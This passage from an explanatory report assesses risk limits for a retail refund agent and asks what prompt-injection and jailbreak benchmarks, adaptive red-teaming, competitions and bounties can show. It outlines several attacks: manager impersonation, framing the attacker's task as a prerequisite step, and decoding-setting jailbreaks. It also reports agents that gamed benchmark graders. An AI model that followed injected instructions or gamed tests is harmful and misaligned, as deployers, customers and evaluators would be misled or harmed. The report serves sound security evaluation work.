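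The baseline can also shift from one version to the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. A developer that accepted a 10% rise in risk over the previous version each time would, after five new versions, be accepting 61% more risk than in the original.

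British safety law instead requires risk to be made "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the test to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An employer must adopt a protection unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. There is no formula for deciding cases between these extremes.

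ALARP differs from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a monthly staff review would cost the retailer $600 and prevent $400 of wrong refunds. Under a cost-benefit analysis the retailer would skip the review, but under ALARP it might well have to do it. For the retailer's own money, the cost-benefit answer seems right, because nobody has a duty to spend $600 to save themselves $400. ALARP makes more sense for protecting customers' addresses, because the customers would bear the risk while the retailer saved the $600.

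A more serious weakness of cost-benefit analysis is that it sets no maximum loss. If the agent saved $9,000 a month in wages, it would pass even with losses of $8,000. Ziosi and colleagues add that the method is poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions and to harms that nobody can price.

These methods work better together. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. In the upper region, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits. In the middle region, people tolerate a risk if it is as low as reasonably practicable. In the lower region, regulators usually require no further action. For members of the public, HSE puts the upper boundary at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and the lower one at 1 in a million. The retailer could similarly switch the agent off if losses exceed $2,000 a month, add any worthwhile protection if they are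 below that, and add nothing more if they are below, say, $100.

### Who bears the loss and who sets the limit

The retailer pays for wrong refunds, so its managers may set the limit on those losses as they like. They are less well placed to decide how many customers' addresses the agent may disclose, since the customers would bear the harm and probably don't know the agent exists. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on harm to others.

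In practice, companies often set risk tolerances, sometimes without saying so. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that a developer that states no tolerance still implies one through the protections it chooses, though outsiders can seldom work out what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level, but the raters wanted a maximum stated in terms of probability and severity.

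A company can also shift a loss onto somebody else while appearing to reduce it. For example, the retailer might ask everyone who wants a refund to email a photograph of their passport. Fraud would probably fall, but the agent would then handle thousands of passport images that an attacker could steal. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from HSE, subtracts any risk that a measure transfers to other people from its benefits.

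### Irreversible and catastrophic losses

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse, so a disclosed address calls for a larger margin than a lost $2,000. Some regulators also lower the probability they allow faster than the harm grows. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

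Averages are a poor guide to very large losses. A one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing $2 million has the same average loss as losing $2,000 every month, but losing $2 million at once could bankrupt a small shop. HSE also holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

This is why the claim allows some wrong refunds but no disclosures. A few wrong refunds in a test would be within the limit, whereas a single disclosed record would stop the deployment. Since no test can prove that disclosures will never happen, the claim also needs a different kind of evidence. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. The order-lookup tool should therefore refuse to return another customer's order even when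 the model requests it, and engineers can check that rule directly.

### When one element changes

Suppose the retailer gives the agent a new tool that issues gift cards to customers whose parcels are late. The system no longer matches the recorded configuration, so the old test results are about a different agent. The definition of the loss is also too narrow, because the agent could give away $50,000 in gift cards without breaking a limit that counts only refunds. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, states the general rule that potential damage grows directly with the trust and permissions a user has granted. The retailer would have to add gift cards to the claim and test again, but its check of the lookup tool would still be valid if the new tool cannot read customer records.

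A public sign-up page invalidates the claim even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose the retailer assumed that one attacker could control no more than 10 accounts because it only opened accounts for people who had already bought something. If each account can send 100 messages a month and receive at most $200 in automatic refunds, the attacker would get $2,000 even if every attack succeeded. Once anyone with an email address can open an account, the attacker might open 500, send 50,000 messages and collect $100,000. The earlier test results would still be accurate, but only for an attacker with 10 accounts.

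## What benchmark scores can and cannot show

The easiest evidence to get for the retailer's claim is the result of a test someone else has already run. A supplier might report that only 2% of attacks on its model succeeded in a well-known benchmark, and the retailer has to work out what that implies for a limit of $2,000 a month. A security benchmark consists of a fixed set of attacks, a system under test, a judge that decides whether each attack worked, and a score. The score is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts the judge counted as successful.

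### AgentDojo's simulated offices and banks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for prompt injection that researchers were still using in 2026. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, each with made-up data and working tools. A user task might ask the agent to pay the bill in a file. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark hides the attacker's text where the agent will read it, perhaps in the bill itself, and then runs the agent.

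The original version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. It paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, so the bank environment's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks made 144 cases. The whole benchmark had 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has since grown to more than 900 combinations.

The judge is ordinary code that checks whether the money has left the simulated bank account after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues decided not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

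AgentDojo reports how often an agent completes users' tasks when it is not under attack, how often it completes them correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. A buyer needs all three figures because an incompetent agent can look secure. Among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models failed at the attacker's task even when they accepted it.

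A benchmark score also depends on how the benchmark defines success. One injection task told the travel agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack counted as successful only if the agent did both, so its success rate was 0% even though the agent often did one of them. A retailer worried about disclosure would still count the email as a successful attack, even if the hotel booking failed.

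One defence in the paper cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The model had to choose its tools before reading any untrusted text, so an agent asked to summarise emails would not have the tool for sending them. This worked mainly because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacker needed to change something. But in 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. This is always true of the refund agent, which uses the same tool to pay refunds whether or not they are owed, so the retailer would learn very little from the 7.5% figure.

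A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, may be closer to the retailer's situation. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn has longer tasks, including shopping, and some of the instructions from third parties are *helpful*. The refund agent also has to act on some of what strangers write.

### The MLCommons comparison with and without attack

*Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks, compares each system's answers with and without jailbreaks. The testers send a model 1,200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, and a language model acting as judge labels each answer as violating the rules or not. A program then rewrites every prompt with every jailbreak technique in the benchmark, such as role-play or translation, and the same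 judge labels the new answers. The Resilience Gap is the fall in the share of non-violating answers.

Across 39 text models, that share fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of about 20 percentage points. Thirty-five of the models received a lower grade under attack. The comparison helps separate the effect of the jailbreaks from a model's ordinary tendency to give harmful answers. The gap is misleading on its own, though, because a model that gave harmful answers to 60% of prompts in both conditions would have a gap of zero. MLCommons therefore reports both scores and the difference.

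In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a grade of "Good" means that the model's violation rate was between half and one and a half times that of a reference model, which is a range of 7.7% to 23.1%. A buyer who saw only the grade would probably not guess that it allowed 23 harmful answers in every 100.

Goel and colleagues state that the grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The score also gives every technique equal weight, although some had a large effect and at least one had almost none. Suppose one technique works 90% of the time and nine others never work. The average success rate is 9%, but an attacker who knows the working technique succeeds 90% of the time. Adding ten more useless techniques would halve the average without making the model safer.

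Version 0.5 is a draft that covers single English prompts. MLCommons withheld the names of the models, so nobody can use this version to look up a product. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) argued that ad hoc selections of jailbreaks are hard to defend and introduced a method that starts from a classification of jailbreaks.

### Leaked questions and exploitable tests

Anybody can download AgentDojo's tasks, and the 1,200 MLCommons prompts come from a public practice set, although MLCommons keeps its attack techniques secret. Public test items can end up in a model's training data, with or without the developer's knowledge. A model that has learned to refuse those items will score better but may be no harder to attack with new ones.

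Some testers, including the security company Gray Swan in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keep their questions private for this reason. That may not be enough. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, suspect that a model trained on the general format of such tests can score higher without seeing the actual questions. Their paper came out of an April 2026 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

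An agent can also get a high score by attacking the benchmark. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to do this. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. On FieldWorkArena, according to a summary on daily.dev, it only had to submit an empty pair of braces, because the grading program did not check the content of answers. The correct answers to WebArena's 812 web-navigation tasks were in files that the agent could open.

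The Berkeley researchers designed their agent to cheat, so its success on the eight benchmarks does not show how many published scores came from cheating. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks*, that benchmark scores measure "nothing". The eight benchmarks measure ability, not resistance to attack, and did not include AgentDojo. But security tests can have the same flaws. One of the seven recurring weaknesses the researchers listed was a judge model that reads an agent's output with no protection against instructions hidden in it.

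### The Dagstuhl remedies

Abdelnabi and colleagues write mainly about benchmarks for agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software. They sort these benchmarks' weaknesses into three classes: vulnerabilities in the benchmark itself, staleness, and uncertainty about what the agent does while it runs.

Vulnerabilities are a particular problem in security benchmarks because the skill under test is finding ways around a system's protections. An agent may find it easier to break into the answer file than to find a subtle flaw in a well-checked program. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore want the test environment to be more secure than the target, with the answers behind separate access rights. They would also plant canaries, random values that an agent has no reason to read unless it is cheating, and distrust the score of any agent that repeated one. Before using a benchmark,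 its designers could give an agent a budget of, say, $10,000 to try to cheat on it. If the agent fails, later scores are more likely to reflect real ability.

Outdated benchmarks are an old problem in computer security. Researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, though the datasets were obsolete within two years. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. Changing the tasks makes scores from different years hard to compare, so they suggest keeping a stable set of tasks alongside a regularly refreshed one.

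Benchmark attacks also become outdated. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any particular attack. Repeating the user's instructions after every tool result worked reasonably well against their standard injection, but they expected it to fail against one containing an instruction to ignore *future* instructions. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add such attacks. A score obtained with the original injections is weak evidence of how well a system would resist an attacker who adapts.

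Runtime uncertainty arises partly because an agent may act differently each time it is given the same task. It may also interfere with its own test. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a faulty testing program, sees it crash and reports a flaw in the software being tested. The judge checks only that something crashed, so it wrongly counts the report as a success. The proposed remedies are to run each task many times, report the worst results as well as the average, and monitor the agent's actions from outside its environment. Repeated runs would also matter for the refund agent, since an email that fails once may work on another attempt.

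### What an attack success rate estimates

A benchmark can be fresh and well protected and still produce a score that nobody can interpret. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often compare attack success rates that measure different things. It gives the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, and a doctor wants to use them to judge how future patients will do. If the researchers had followed patients on the new treatment for two years and those on the old one for three, the comparison wouldn't show which treatment was better, however many patients took part.

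An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of some underlying probability, which the testers have to define. They need to specify what counts as success, which attacker goals they are sampling from, and what resources and information the attacker has. They must also say how they combine several attempts at the same goal. With one attempt per goal, the quantity is

> *α* = Pr[*s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1]

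where *P* is a harmful request drawn at random from the chosen distribution, *L*(*P*) is the system's response, and *s* equals 1 if that response truly meets the definition of success. If the attacker gets *K* attempts and needs only one to work, the quantity becomes the probability that *s* equals 1 for at least one of the *K* responses. People call both of these the attack success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each reported rate measures the quantity it is meant to. The retailer's claim concerns an attacker who can send 1,000 messages a month and learns from the replies. Comparing that claim with a benchmark that allows one attempt per goal lacks conceptual coherence, even if the measurements are perfect.

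### One attempt against the best of 392

The paper's main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. One method, GCG, adds a specially computed string of characters to the request and had a success rate of 31%. The other, Generation Exploitation, changes the settings that control how the model picks its words and had a success rate of 89%.

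Huang and colleagues judged one response per request for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. Even a weak attack does well with so many tries. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or 98%.

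Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 responses to each request under every setting. For the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the one-attempt success rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is), but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. More randomness reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed.

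They then tested without a jailbreak, sending 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. They got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a jailbreak's best result from 50 attempts should show that it beats sending the unaltered request 50 times.

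The same arithmetic applies to models much newer than Llama 2. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single jailbreak attempt on a request about chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon. If instead 1.4% of the requests always worked on Astra and the rest never did, repeating a request would not help the attacker. The one-attempt average is the same in both cases, so a buyer needs results for repeated attempts.

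### Harmless prompts and mistaken judges

A benchmark's requests can make its scores invalid, whatever the model answers. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy for one request, clearly comply for two, and be borderline for the other seven. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for OpenAI's models, but that is little evidence of weak security if the policy allowed most of the answers.

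Judges introduce errors of their own. If a judge recognises a share *t* of the truly successful attacks and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes, the expected score is

> *t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and a judge classifies each attack as a success or a failure. On system A, the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On system B, it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet A looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the order of two real models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku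 and 36% for Sonnet.

The same formula applies to the MLCommons results. Goel and colleagues checked their judge on 921 items they had altered with the attack techniques. It passed 17.1% of violating answers as acceptable and flagged 29.7% of acceptable answers as violating. They admit this is not accurate enough for a full release. In the attack tests, the judge labelled an average of 39.9% of answers as violating. Solving 0.829*α* + 0.297(1 − *α*) = 0.399 gives a true rate of violating answers, *α*, of only about 19%.

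Those error rates can't be right for the ordinary prompts. At those rates, a model that never gave a violating answer would still have scored 29.7%, but the average score without attack was 20.1%. Unless the 921 items were unrepresentative, the judge must raise fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts than on altered ones. Some of the 20-point Resilience Gap may therefore come from the judge rather than the jailbreaks.

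The retailer can largely avoid this problem, as AgentDojo does. Whoever writes the customer's email for a test knows whether the refund is owed, and the retailer can check the payment log to see whether the agent paid it.

### Skill at security tasks and other substitutes

Some benchmarks with "security" in their descriptions measure how well a model attacks or repairs other software. Cybench, for example, has 40 hacking challenges, and CyberGym tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities. Being good at these tasks does not make the model itself secure, as the Berryville Institute pointed out. Abdelnabi and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether an agent is both effective at security work and safe to deploy.

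Safety scores are another poor substitute. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including under common jailbreak techniques. But a refund request is not harmful in itself, so a model that reliably refuses to help build weapons may still pay a refund that is not owed.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only measure was the proportion of tests passed or failed. This would count a wrong $5 refund and a disclosed home address as one failure each. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate for each kind of harmful request by how often people make it. This is reasonable for ordinary misuse but not for attackers,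 because they will repeat any request that works.

### Regression tests, screening and fair comparisons

Benchmarks are most useful for catching regressions, which are faults that appear or return when a system changes. The retailer rents its model, and the developer may replace it with a new version at any time. Goel and colleagues recommend setting a maximum Resilience Gap for release and testing again after every model update. Old attacks are fine for this, because the retailer wants to know whether the new version has lost a protection the old one had.

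AgentDojo's design would be easy to copy. The retailer could write 40 ordinary customer emails and 10 attacker goals, such as refunding the same order twice, and combine them into 400 test cases. It should also run the 40 emails without attacks, in case an update makes the agent refuse every request. If attacks succeeded in 4 cases with the old version and 60 with the new one, the retailer should not switch, but a change from 4 to 6 could easily be chance.

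A benchmark can also serve as the low bar that McGraw recommended for commercial products. A model that follows injections published two years ago is unlikely to resist an attacker who writes new ones, so the retailer can reject it early.

Finally, benchmarks allow buyers to compare models if each model faces the same attacks, number of attempts and attacker's budget, and the judge is about equally accurate on each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI tested whether the models would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, so a buyer worried about such help has good reason to treat the four differently. To choose a model for refunds,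 the retailer would have to run the 400 cases on each candidate inside the retailer's own agent, with the same instructions and tools.

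## Testing with attackers who adapt, and measuring their effort

The retailer tests every candidate model on the same 400 cases. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out how a thief would read the agent's reply and change the next email. Suppose most of the successful attacks impersonate a manager, and the retailer installs a filter that blocks any email claiming to come from one. The attack success rate falls from 15% to almost zero. But a thief who knows about the filter will stop impersonating managers, so the new rate mainly shows how many of the old attacks relied on that trick.

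An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack in response. Researchers in image recognition learned to test against such attackers after simple variants of known attacks kept breaking published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second*, written in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. People who proposed a defence usually tested it on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and without adjusting it to the defence.

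### Twelve defences that failed against attackers who knew them

The researchers tested 12 published defences, ranging from extra instructions in the prompt to retraining the model on examples of attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work and put substantial resources into it. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

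None of the attack methods was fundamentally new. Each one proposes some attacks, scores how close they came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. One method calculates from the model's parameters which changes to the text would help. Another trains a second language model by rewarding it for attacks that score well, and a third has a language model produce variations on the most promising attempts so far. For the fourth, the researchers recruited more than 500 people through an online competition to write the attacks.

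Human attackers are expensive, but in 2025 a serious test still needed them. In image recognition, a program using little compute can find better attacks than any person can, but skilled people routinely outdid the programs that attacked language models. GCG, the string-computing method that Huang and colleagues had tried on Llama 2, takes 256,000 queries to tune a string of only 20 tokens. In one comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second*, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

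Two of the defences were simple enough for any retailer to copy. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. The researchers' own search program then got above 95% against both, and the human participants found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little to stop that attack, because the attack doesn't contradict the request. AgentDojo's designers had predicted that this kind of defence would fail once somebody wrote an attack for it.

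The 90% figure isn't a forecast for the refund agent, because the researchers used far more computing power than a refund thief would pay for and tested each defence separately, while a commercial product usually combines several. Products that combine defences still need adaptive testing. In 2026 a vendor hired by Anthropic tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. The agent had three layers of defence, and the reported attack success rate was 0.00%. A security blogger, wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, then aimed an attack at that configuration and got success rates of 60% to 80% on a small sample. Both results can be accurate, because the vendor's 720 runs covered only 72 scenarios and the blogger needed just one attack that was not among them.

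Developers still publish results from fixed attacks, though some state the limits of those results. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues (2026) test a model that the company Reflection released in November. They planted one standard message in the material that the agent read, and it succeeded in 3.1% of 949 runs. When they added a short policy telling the agent to ignore instructions in such material, the rate fell to 0.3%. On a second set of tasks, it fell from 3.6% to zero. They note that these figures measure resistance to one fixed attack, not to attackers who adapt. Their caution is justified because the policy is a prompting defence, like the two whose attack success rates rose from 1% to over 95%.

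### The Gray Swan competition

A competition is a practical way to recruit adaptive attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran for three weeks in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. Each of the 41 scenarios placed an agent partway through a legitimate job, such as sorting email or reviewing code. Participants wrote the text in one place that an outsider might plausibly control. They saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to cause. They could watch the agent respond, revise the text and try again as often as they liked.

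After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). These rates are for the specific configurations tested. For example, most models ran with step-by-step reasoning off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on.

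A rate of 0.5% can be falsely reassuring because it doesn't show how many scenarios somebody broke. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A thief needs only one working attack, so for the refund agent the number of broken scenarios is usually the figure to ask for.

The published rates also leave out some attacks that would hurt the retailer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action *and* its final message hid this from the user. Concealment matters when the victim reads that message, but the refund agent's message goes to the thief, so the theft can succeed without it. Whether or not they hid it, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly double its published rate, and the most robust models, including Claude Opus 4.5,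 did so 1% to 3% of the time.

In another respect the competition was harsher than real life, because competitors could see the agent's whole conversation and few real attackers can. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. The bound applies only to attackers about as skilled as the competitors, and it doesn't cover a customer who writes back after the agent refuses a request.

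Some participants were much more skilled than others. One wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on every model, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A tester's success against easy targets is therefore a poor guide to how they would do against a hard one.

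Across the 13 models, a model's maker predicted its resistance to attack better than its score on a difficult science exam did. The exam scores were only weakly related to resistance, and that relationship could easily have been chance, so the retailer also can't assume that a smarter model is harder to fool.

Gray Swan has since turned the competition into a series, with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Newer models have also improved on the company's tests. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, and in September it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on a similar external benchmark. A buyer can use a ranking to choose between models, but the retailer can't use it to work out how many emails a thief would have to send.

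### When repeated attempts are not independent

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Under the retailer's claim, the attacker can send 1,000 messages a month. To keep the monthly chance of even one disclosed record below 5%, each message's chance of success would have to be less than about 1 in 19,500.

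Real attempts are seldom independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show an attacker doing much worse than the formula predicts. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% after eight tries and come very close to 100% long before the 200th. The scenarios probably varied in difficulty, with attacks succeeding almost immediately in some and failing all 200 times in others.

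With the safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. That matches 8 out of 14, and the rate without safeguards matches 11 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, with the safeguards protecting three of them. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded against the same model, even without safeguards.

Attackers can succeed more often as they learn. In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as it would if every attempt had the same chance of success. But on several models the success rate rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because somebody had found a strategy that worked and applied it elsewhere. A test that ended after 3,000 attempts would have missed the change.

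An attack that has worked once is also likely to work again. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again. For the refund agent, this repeat rate matters more than the chance that any one email works, because the thief can keep sending an email that has worked.

The defender can also change the pattern. A retailer might close an account after three suspicious emails, forcing the thief to use a new one, or notice the first wrong refund and fix the weakness before the second. Competition organisers don't expel people for attacking the models, so their curves show results against a defender who doesn't react.

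### Expert hours to a first break

A success rate depends heavily on which attempts the testers count, so some testers measure effort instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. Experts looked for a universal jailbreak for each model, one that works across a range of forbidden requests. They needed ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

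Managers can understand an attack's difficulty more easily in hours of expert work than in percentages, and they can put a price on those hours. At an assumed $300 an hour, an attack that takes seven hours costs $2,100, slightly more than the retailer is prepared to lose to one attacker in a month.

But the two times measure different kinds of work. On the first model, the expert found and used a flaw that was already public. On the second, public flaws were not enough, and the experts had to invent a new attack. The 40-fold figure is good evidence that the second developer had dealt with the easy attacks, but it is a valid measure of the model's strength only until the new attack becomes public. After that, the next person might need only minutes to break the same model.

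The seven-hour figure also comes from one team and one category of request, biology. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer. It also found that jailbreaks outside biology were often much easier to find, and that some recent models still fell to basic, widely known attacks. It has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. A supplier that quotes the seven-hour figure to someone buying a refund agent is citing a result for the most strongly defended category of request, and an attack on the refund agent may take much less time.

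A test may also end without anyone breaking the system. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. That is stronger evidence than seven hours, but not necessarily 140 times stronger. A thousand people who each spend an hour will mostly try the same obvious attacks, which one expert working for 1,000 hours would get past in the first week. The result also doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work on only one kind of request, since those would not have counted as universal.

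Total hours of testing can also mislead because they don't show how long an attacker needs to succeed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 1,000 hours of testing with one outside firm and 500 with another, and says that Reflection trained the model on the failures found in earlier rounds. That was a sensible use of the time, but the testers may have found their first successful attack in the first ten minutes of those 1,500 hours.

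Automation is changing how much testing an expert can do in an hour. An expert may spend ten minutes starting an AI attacker that then makes thousands of attempts overnight. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its own competitions, so Shade can try in its first minute a trick that took a participant a week to work out. Expert hours measured in 2025 therefore can't be compared with hours measured in late 2026 unless both testers had similar tools.

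### What a bounty price measures

NIST's goal is to make an exploit cost more than attackers can afford, and a bounty is the most direct way to measure that cost. The retailer could offer $5,000 to the first person who gets the test version of the agent to pay a refund it doesn't owe. If somebody claims the money on the first afternoon, a working attack is cheap. If several capable people try for a month and fail, finding one probably takes more than $5,000 worth of their time.

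A standing offer reflects progress in attack methods better than a count of hours does. Someone with a new AI attacker or a newly leaked attack can find the weakness more cheaply, and the offer gives them a reason to report it. The retailer then learns that the price of finding the weakness has fallen, even if it doesn't know why.

An unclaimed bounty doesn't show whether 50 experts failed or nobody tried. The retailer still needs to know who tried and for how long, which the price was supposed to make unnecessary. Low bounties are the least informative, because an expert who can earn $5,000 in a week elsewhere has no reason to spend two weeks on the refund agent. The retailer may mistake this lack of interest for security.

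Competition prizes aren't market prices. Gray Swan's $40,000 in prizes works out to about 15 cents for each of the 271,588 attempts, so even at the 0.5% success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a working attack cost the organisers only about $30 in prize money. People also enter competitions for practice and reputation, and most of them would not work for a client at 15 cents a try. Still, an organisation with the right audience can collect working attacks cheaply.

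The cost of finding an attack also differs from its value to a thief, who can reuse it at other shops that rent the same model. If the attack brings in $2,000 a month from each of 20 shops, a thief can justify spending $40,000 to find it, which is more than any single shop will want to offer. The retailer can use a bounty to estimate the cost of finding an attack, but should not expect to outbid thieves.

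Gray Swan and several AI developers are running a larger test of the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bounty, with large prizes, for prompt injections that work against agent software already in commercial use. Results from such software should be more useful to buyers than those from simulated scenarios, particularly if the organisers publish how much effort went into failed attacks.

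### Success at each budget

A curve of attack success against budget shows how quickly a system weakens as the attacker's budget grows, which cannot be seen from a single percentage, number of hours or price. The horizontal axis gives the number of attempts or the dollars spent, and the vertical axis gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt has worked by that point. The retailer can then find its own attacker's budget on the curve. Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 4 Argon, at 150 attempts and at the attacker's full budget, are two points on such a curve.

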